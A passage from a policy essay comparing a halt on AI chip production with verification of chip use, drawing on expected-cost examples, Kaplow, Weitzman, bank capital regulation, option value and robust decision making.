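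But Alexander accepts that Plan A's ban on new models with openly published weights would reduce freedom, because users would depend on services that a government can censor. Plan A's requirement that companies publish their algorithms is meant to compensate, since any company with enough compute could then build a comparable model. Alexander is less confident in this than Plan A is, because a government could ban open weights and never impose the publication requirement. The United States could also order foreign companies to block American users.

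This weakness comes from the number of separate decisions in Plan A. Governments could adopt the controls that give them power without the measures that disperse it. A simple production limit would give officials less discretion, since they would not choose which models companies could train. Someone would still have to decide how to divide the permitted chips. A complete halt would preserve the present distribution, in which a few American companies own most of the world's AI compute.

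Plan A would make that distribution more equal, which worries Forethought for another reason. China would nearly catch up with the United States in compute and have access to the same algorithms. If the agreement then collapsed and neither side destroyed the other's chips, China's industrial strength might help it win the race, and Forethought fears that a Chinese victory would end in a single global dictatorship. Forethought does not consider this objection decisive, because it thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

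## Choosing when the facts are uncertain

Whether governments should halt chip production or verify how chips are used depends on several things nobody knows, including how often a cheat could fool inspectors, when AI will become dangerous and how long an agreement would last. A short calculation shows how much each matters.

### A worked example

Suppose a halt costs society 30 and still leaves a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs 100. Use verification costs 10 and works with probability p. If it fails, the catastrophe happens. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The expected costs are:

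- halt: 30 + 0.1 × 100 = 40
- use verification: 10 + (1 − p) × 100 = 110 − 100p

Verification is better than a halt only if p exceeds 0.7. In the earlier example, each of the five steps had a 95 per cent chance of working, so p was about 0.77 and verification would be better. If each step has a 90 per cent chance, p is about 0.59 and the halt is better. Nobody has tested a full-scale system, so we don't know which figure is closer to the truth.

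The required p also rises with the size of the catastrophe. Verification needs to work only half the time if the loss is 50, but p must exceed 0.88 if the loss is 1,000, because the 20 that verification saves is then small compared with the loss. People who agree completely about the technology can therefore disagree about the policy if they expect catastrophes of different sizes.

The calculation so far assumes that governments adopt whichever measure they prefer and keep it. Suppose instead that without any agreement the expected loss is 60. Let h be the chance that governments adopt and keep a halt, and v the chance that they adopt and keep verification. Verification is then better if:

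v × (60 − (110 − 100p)) > h × (60 − 40)

This simplifies to p > 0.5 + 0.2 × h ÷ v. The table shows the required p for different values of h ÷ v, and for a more dangerous world in which the expected loss without an agreement is 90.

| Chance of a lasting halt ÷ chance of lasting verification | Required p, loss of 60 without agreement | Required p, loss of 90 without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.57 | 0.37 |
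| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.90 | Verification never wins |

The choice can reverse in either direction depending on how likely each measure is to last. If p is 0.6, a halt is better on technical grounds, but verification becomes the better choice if it is three times as likely to last. If p is 0.8, verification is technically better, but governments should prefer a halt if it is twice as likely to last. The record of export controls suggests that costly limits on sales are hard to maintain, while the record of arms control suggests that governments resist intrusive inspections, so it isn't obvious which measure is more likely to last.

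A halt that collapses may also be worse than no halt. Suppose it causes a loss of 15 before it collapses, and the world then faces the same expected loss of 60. The total is 75, so a halt is worth starting only if its chance of lasting is above about 43 per cent. This threshold is too high if the halt leaves the world with fewer chips or better safety research, since either would reduce the later risk.

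### Rules and standards

Economists and regulators have studied similar choices in law, pollution control and banking. Forethought's critique of Plan A explicitly uses one of their ideas, option value. The others come from work in those fields, so applying them to AI chips is an extrapolation.

A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a law against driving too fast is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard required afterwards, when it judges whether a particular driver went too fast. Rules take more work to write because someone has to study the problem in advance. Standards take more work to use because each driver has to guess what a court would decide and each court has to work it out again. Rules therefore usually take less work overall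 when the conduct happens often.

The same comparison applies to training runs. A rule is cheaper if:

number of decisions × saving per decision > extra cost of writing the rule

Suppose regulators would have to spend an extra $90 million on research to write a rule defining which training runs are safe, and the rule would then save $1.8 million on each decision. It would pay for itself after 50 decisions. Just over 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, so judging each one separately might have been cheaper at that threshold. At 10^22 FLOP there would be far more runs, so a rule would make more sense. But if better algorithms made the rule obsolete within two years, regulators would have to make 50 decisions in that time to recover the cost.

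Another disadvantage of a standard is that it influences people through the threat of a later judgement, which is of little use if the harm is a catastrophe. Regulators would therefore have to judge each training run before it began, as under a licensing system.

Kaplow separates when a law's content is decided from how simple the law is. A rule can be complicated, like a tax code, and a standard can be simple, like "drive carefully." A detailed rule can be as precise as a detailed standard if lawmakers can write it. Critics often say that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct, but they may be comparing a simple rule with a detailed standard.

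A ban on new AI chips and a ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP are both rules, so governments cannot use Kaplow's theory to choose between them. The theory is more useful for deciding whether officials should also approve individual projects, as Plan A's joint body would when judging whether an algorithm is too dangerous.

### A cap or a tax

A government that wants fewer AI chips could cap production or tax each chip. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) shows that a regulator with perfect information can achieve the same result either way, whatever activity it regulates. The choice matters when the regulator is unsure what the restriction will cost. With a cap, it knows how many chips factories will make but not the cost of the restriction. A tax limits what anyone will pay to avoid making or buying a chip, but leaves the number of chips uncertain.

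Weitzman treats the thing the regulator wants as a good, so clean air takes the place of pollution. For chips, the good is restraint, meaning chips that nobody makes. The advantage of a tax over a cap is approximately:

advantage of a tax = σ² × (B″ + C″) ÷ (2 × C″²)

Here σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the cost of one more unit of restraint. C″ is how quickly that cost rises as restraint increases. B″ is how quickly the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is negative because each additional unit helps less. A negative result means the cap is better.

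Suppose σ² is 4 and C″ is 1. If B″ is −3, the result is −4 and the cap is better. If B″ is −0.5, the result is +1 and the tax is better. In general, the cap is better when benefits curve more sharply than costs. Weitzman's examples of sharp curves include the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's attack. A cap would also be better for AI chips if danger began abruptly at some amount of compute. If every additional chip added about the same small risk, a tax would be better.

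Uncertainty about the benefits does not appear in the formula, so being unsure how dangerous AI is would not by itself affect a regulator's choice. But Weitzman assumes that surprises about costs are unrelated to surprises about benefits, and for AI they probably are related. If AI turns out to be more capable than expected, chips become more valuable, so restraint costs more. AI may also become more dangerous, so restraint brings a larger benefit. Under a tax, companies would then pay and buy more chips when restraint mattered most.

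Weitzman gives a corrected formula for this case, in which a positive correlation between costs and benefits favours the cap. In the example where the tax was better by 1, a covariance of 1 between the cost and benefit surprises removes the tax's advantage, and a covariance of 2 makes the cap better by 1. This is probably the theory's strongest argument for capping chips instead of taxing them.

A cap also suits this industry because a handful of companies make advanced AI chips, and they share suppliers. A tax is most useful when there are many producers with unrelated costs, because those who can cut production cheaply will cut the most. Weitzman also notes that mistakes with prices can be disastrous more often than mistakes with quantities, so cautious planners may prefer to set quantities. For instance, a government that needs a certain number of aircraft for an emergency rescue would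 be unwise to set a price and rely on it to bring in enough of them.

The formula leaves out monitoring and enforcement, although Weitzman discusses them in a footnote. If a regulator cannot easily measure an activity but can easily check whether someone passes a simple test, a fixed requirement may work better than a price. "No new AI chips" is close to such a test, while a tax would require inspectors to count every chip.

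An agreement between the United States and China would involve two regulators. Weitzman (2019) extends the theory to multiple jurisdictions in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, and finds that each should apply the original test to its own costs and benefits, provided that their uncertainties are independent. That condition is doubtful for AI because researchers in both countries use similar methods, so a new algorithm could surprise both governments at once.

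None of this shows that governments should limit production instead of verifying use, because Weitzman compares quantities with prices, and a cap on chips and a limit on training compute both fix a quantity. Banking regulation is a closer comparison.

### Simple and complex bank rules

A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before its creditors do. Regulators can divide capital by the bank's total assets, which gives the leverage ratio. They can also weight each asset by its estimated risk before dividing, which gives the risk-weighted ratio. A bank with $4 of capital for every $100 of assets has a leverage ratio of 4 per cent. If half its assets have a risk weight of zero and the other half a weight of 50 per cent, its risk-weighted assets are $25 and its risk-weighted ratio is 16 per cent.

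Counting chips resembles the leverage ratio in bank regulation because it includes every chip, whether or not the owner uses it dangerously. Verifying how chips are used resembles risk weighting. It is more precise if the assessment is right, but an error can make a dangerous activity look safe.

The first international agreement on bank capital, in 1988, was 30 pages long and had five risk weights. Its successor in 2004 was 347 pages long and let banks calculate many of the weights with their own models, which might take a large bank millions of calculations. Kwak (2012) summarises the case for such detail as "a complicated world needs complicated rules", and describes most of the debate until then as a shouting match over broad principles.

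Haldane and Madouros (2012) argue, with evidence, in *The dog and the frisbee* that simple rules can work better than complex ones when nobody knows the probabilities of future events, because fitting a detailed model to a short history means treating accidents as patterns. Andrew Haldane was then the Bank of England's director for financial stability. The title refers to how a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant.

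They examined about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which failed or needed government help during the financial crisis. The banks that failed had entered the crisis with leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than those of the banks that survived, but their risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different. A simple measure based on the market value of a bank's shares had about ten times the explanatory power of the risk-weighted ratio.

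The result reversed when Haldane and Madouros looked at about 8,500 American banks, most of them small. The risk-weighted ratio was a statistically significant predictor of failure, and the leverage ratio was not. They suggest two explanations. Small banks may be simple enough for risk weights to work well. Alternatively, American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, so they may have bought riskier assets that did not affect it.

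To test the first explanation, Haldane and Madouros tried to predict failures among these banks with a model that combined five measures, including capital, earnings and liquidity. When they fitted the model to random samples of 100 banks, it did worse than each of the five measures alone, and even worse than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failure. With samples of 1,000, the model improved enough to beat that assumption, but liquidity alone still did better.

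AI regulators have far less data than this, since no one has observed the kind of catastrophe they want to prevent. A regulator that tried to calculate the danger of each training run would have no examples to fit a model to. Monitoring software has a similar weakness against disguises that were not in its training data. The banking results support simple rules for AI only by analogy, because nobody has shown that the number of chips in a country predicts an AI catastrophe the way the leverage ratio predicted bank failures.

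The second explanation for the reversal is a bigger problem for a limit on chips. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less useful once regulators make it a target, because people change their behaviour to satisfy it. The BSA's *Leverage ratio review interim report* makes this objection on behalf of British building societies, which mainly lend money for homes. It argues that relying chiefly on a leverage ratio encourages firms to take more risk, and that some banks that failed in the crisis were not highly leveraged. Building societies hold many low-risk assets, so they had a commercial interest in keeping risk weights. But the objection fits what happened with chips, where designers responded to American export limits by making products that fell slightly below the threshold.

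Later work supports simple rules, with qualifications. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues find in *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* that simple methods can do better than complex ones at setting capital requirements, especially when data are scarce. This confirmation is only partly independent, because two members of the team, Gerd Gigerenzer and Sujit Kapadia, also did the research behind Haldane and Madouros's test of the large banks. Trapanese, in *Regulatory complexity uncertainty and systemic risk*, written at the Bank of Italy, favours moving towards simpler rules and regards the final Basel III accord as a step in that direction.

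Haldane and Madouros recommend putting both measures on a more equal footing, rather than replacing risk weights entirely, to prevent banks from exploiting either one. They also describe floors that limit how far a bank's own model can reduce its requirements. When the 2004 agreement took effect, for example, a bank's total requirement initially could not fall below 80 per cent of its requirement under the 1988 rules.

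An AI agreement could use a similar floor. Suppose a cap requires a country to give up 6 million of the 10 million chips it wants. With good verification, the country could regain up to 20 per cent of those 6 million, or 1.2 million chips. If the verification system then proved faulty, the country would have at most 5.2 million chips instead of 10 million.

Haldane and Madouros also connect their argument to Weitzman's. They compare a ban ("Thou shalt not") with a conditional rule ("Thou shalt provided the internal model is correct") and expect the ban to be less fallible. Verifying chip use relies on the second type of rule, because a chip owner may continue only if the monitoring system correctly identifies the work as harmless. But a ban can become complicated too. The consultation document for the Volcker rule, an American ban on banks trading for their own profit, ran to 298 pages.

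### What governments can undo

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, a paper about whether to develop or preserve a natural area. Society can develop a preserved area later but may never be able to restore a developed one. Preservation therefore has an extra benefit if people will later learn more about the area's value, because they can still act on what they learn. Arrow and Fisher called this benefit quasi-option value, and it exists even if society does not mind taking risks.

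The same reasoning applies to expanding the stock of AI chips. Suppose expansion brings a benefit of 20 in the next few years and 40 later, but there is a 50 per cent chance that the larger stock turns out to be dangerous and causes a loss of 100. The government can do one of three things:

- Expand now: 20 + 40 − 0.5 × 100 = 10
- Never expand: 0
- Wait until the danger is known, then expand only if it is safe: 0.5 × 40 = 20

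The government should expand if it has to decide once and for all, but if it can learn more before deciding, it should wait, even though it would give up the early benefit of 20.

The result depends on the government learning while it waits. If nobody could discover the danger without a larger stock, the government would learn nothing by waiting. Expanding later would then be worth 40 − 50 = −10, and expanding now would again be the best choice. Whether learning requires a larger stock is the economic version of the dispute about whether alignment researchers need frontier models.

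Forethought relies on this reasoning when it argues for pausing hardware before software. It lists several questions that might be answered with time, such as whether governments can eliminate covert projects and whether developers can write software that is useless to anyone with few chips. Barnett and colleagues also say that designers of a halt must consider reversibility.

But a halt also has effects that governments cannot undo. People may die of diseases that better AI would have helped to cure. Chip factories may lose engineers who do not return. If a halt pushed China to develop its own lithography machines, China would keep them after the halt ended. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports the measure that leaves more choices open. A halt does so only if these losses are smaller than the danger of a larger stock of chips.

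### Planning for several futures

Calculating option value still requires probabilities, such as the 50 per cent in the example. Robust decision making is a method for cases where experts cannot agree on them. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with several strategies and calculate how each would perform in many possible futures. They look for the conditions in which a promising strategy fails, revise it to handle them, and test it again. They aim for a strategy that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

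Scher and colleagues reason similarly. They propose low compute thresholds to protect against the worst futures, instead of basing the thresholds on a single best estimate.

Analysts often measure performance by regret, the difference between what a strategy costs in a given future and what the best strategy would have cost in the same future. The method can compare four ways of combining a halt with use verification:

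- **Halt first:** governments stop production, fund research on verification and relax the halt once verification works.
- **Verification first:** governments verify use and keep a halt in reserve.
- **Both at once:** governments apply both measures throughout.
- **Research first:** governments develop verification before they commit to anything.

The next table divides the years ahead into an early and a late period and uses the costs from the worked example. A halt costs 15 in each period and leaves a 10 per cent chance of the loss of 100 when danger arrives. Verification costs 5 in each period, and research costs 2. "Open failure" means that governments see verification failing and replace it in the next period if their strategy allows. "Hidden flaw" means that they keep believing it works until the catastrophe.

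| Future | Halt first | Verification first | Both at once | Research first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification works, danger comes late | 22 | 10 | 40 | 7 |
| Verification works, danger comes early | 32 | 10 | 40 | 102 |
| Open failure, danger comes late | 42 | 30 | 50 | 27 |
| Open failure, danger comes early | 42 | 105 | 50 | 102 |
| Hidden flaw, danger comes late | 122 | 110 | 50 | 107 |
| **Largest regret** | 72 | 63 | 33 | 92 |

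Applying both measures has the lowest cost only in the future with a hidden flaw, but its largest regret is smaller than any other strategy's. If that future were left out, halting first would be the most robust choice, with a largest regret of 22. If the other four futures are equally likely, applying both measures has a lower expected cost than halting first once the chance of a hidden flaw exceeds about 13 per cent. Such a flaw is realistic, since one of Kimpson's monitors failed in this way without raising an alarm.

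By leaving out politics, the table favours applying both measures, which would require governments to accept the costs of a halt and the intrusion of inspections together. The results also depend on which futures the table includes. Adding one in which AI never becomes dangerous would make the research-first option look better, since it would cost only 7 if governments then adopted verification anyway.

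### Halt first, then relax

Starting with a halt works only if governments accept the most expensive measure before they have proof that they need it, and are willing to lift it later. Many existing chips also lack the security features that some verification methods require, and a complete halt would prevent factories from making chips that have them. Governments could solve this by letting owners exchange old chips for secure ones, with inspectors watching the old chips being destroyed, but factories would have to keep running to make the replacements.

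Governments should relax the halt when teams paid to cheat can no longer hide a forbidden training run in a large data centre, even with disguises new to the inspectors. Detecting cheating on a single chip would not be enough. Governments could relax the halt in stages, for example by allowing production for monitored data centres that had passed such tests for a year. If algorithms improved so quickly that existing chips became dangerous, governments would also have to restrict the use of those chips.

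### Verification first, with a halt in reserve

This strategy assumes that governments will notice a failure before it causes a catastrophe and can then impose a halt quickly. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is close to this strategy because it keeps a full production halt as a fallback.

A production halt held in reserve becomes less effective the longer it goes unused. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, a two-year delay will raise the number of H100-equivalents left in place from 40 million to about 250 million. Barnett and colleagues say that how well their proposed moratorium works depends on how soon governments can enact it. They add that one country could impose it alone as a last resort, and that this possibility might encourage rivals to cooperate. A production halt would also not stop a training run already under way, so the reserve plan would have to include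 switching off existing chips.

Governments could agree in advance what would trigger the halt. Inspectors might secretly run forbidden training at declared sites, and the halt would begin if the monitors missed it twice in a year. Other triggers could be a refusal to admit inspectors or a certain number of missing chips. In Kaplow's terms, these triggers are rules, while "serious doubt about compliance" would be a standard. A rule would avoid a long argument when there are only days to act, but a cheat could try to stay just within it.

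### Both at once

A production limit and use verification work best together if they do not fail for the same reason, but both rely on accurate records of how many chips exist. A factory that hid part of its output would undermine the production limit and also leave inspectors at declared sites unable to find the hidden chips. Inspectors would need to check production totals against evidence independent of the chip registry, such as sales of high-bandwidth memory.

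Governments must also be willing to pay for both measures. A cap at replacement level would be cheaper than a full halt. If inspectors accounted for nearly all chips over several years and independent teams tried and failed to cheat the system, governments would have good reason to raise the cap. If opposition to the cap threatened the whole agreement, they might have to drop the cap to save verification. Leaks of military or commercial secrets would be a reason to reduce inspections and keep the cap.

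### Research before any commitment

Waiting for better verification makes sense if the danger is some way off and the delay does not make an agreement harder to reach. The worked example gives a rough idea of how long it is worth waiting. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.45. The average is 0.7, so a halt and verification both have an expected cost of 40. If research revealed the true value, governments would choose verification if p were 0.95, at a cost of 15, and a halt if p were 0.45, at a cost of 40. The average cost would be 27.5, a saving of 12.5.

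If each year without an agreement brings a 5 per cent chance of losing 100, the expected loss from a year's delay is 5. Research is then worth waiting for if it takes less than two and a half years, ignoring the cost of the research itself. If the yearly risk is 10 per cent, the limit is 15 months. Most verification methods are still years from use, so waiting for all of them would be hard to justify at either level of risk.

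Delay may also close off options. Scher and colleagues warn that waiting makes several problems more likely, including the spread of hardware, the loosening of supply chain bottlenecks and rapid feedback loops in AI research. A production limit that depends on one lithography company and a few memory manufacturers would be much weaker if competitors appeared. Governments that wait should stop waiting if a new manufacturer starts making advanced chips outside the current supply chain, or if AI systems start to do AI research with little human help. They should also set deadlines for the research. For example, if nobody had tested a network tap in a real data centre by an agreed date, that would be evidence against relying on verification soon.

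### Steps that help under every strategy

Governments can take some steps without choosing between the four strategies. All four require a record of where chips are. Barnett and colleagues rate tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors as "high" in readiness and location tracking built into the hardware as "low". They recommend starting international tracking soon because it will get harder with time.

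Research on verification also helps governments that never expect to use it in a normal agreement. Barnett and colleagues describe a "Last-minute Wake-up", in which world leaders act only after AI has become very advanced and has done substantial harm. They would first respond to the emergency and then monitor computing worldwide. They might have to shut the chips off completely unless verification already worked, in which case they could let hospitals and businesses keep using them for work that inspectors had checked.
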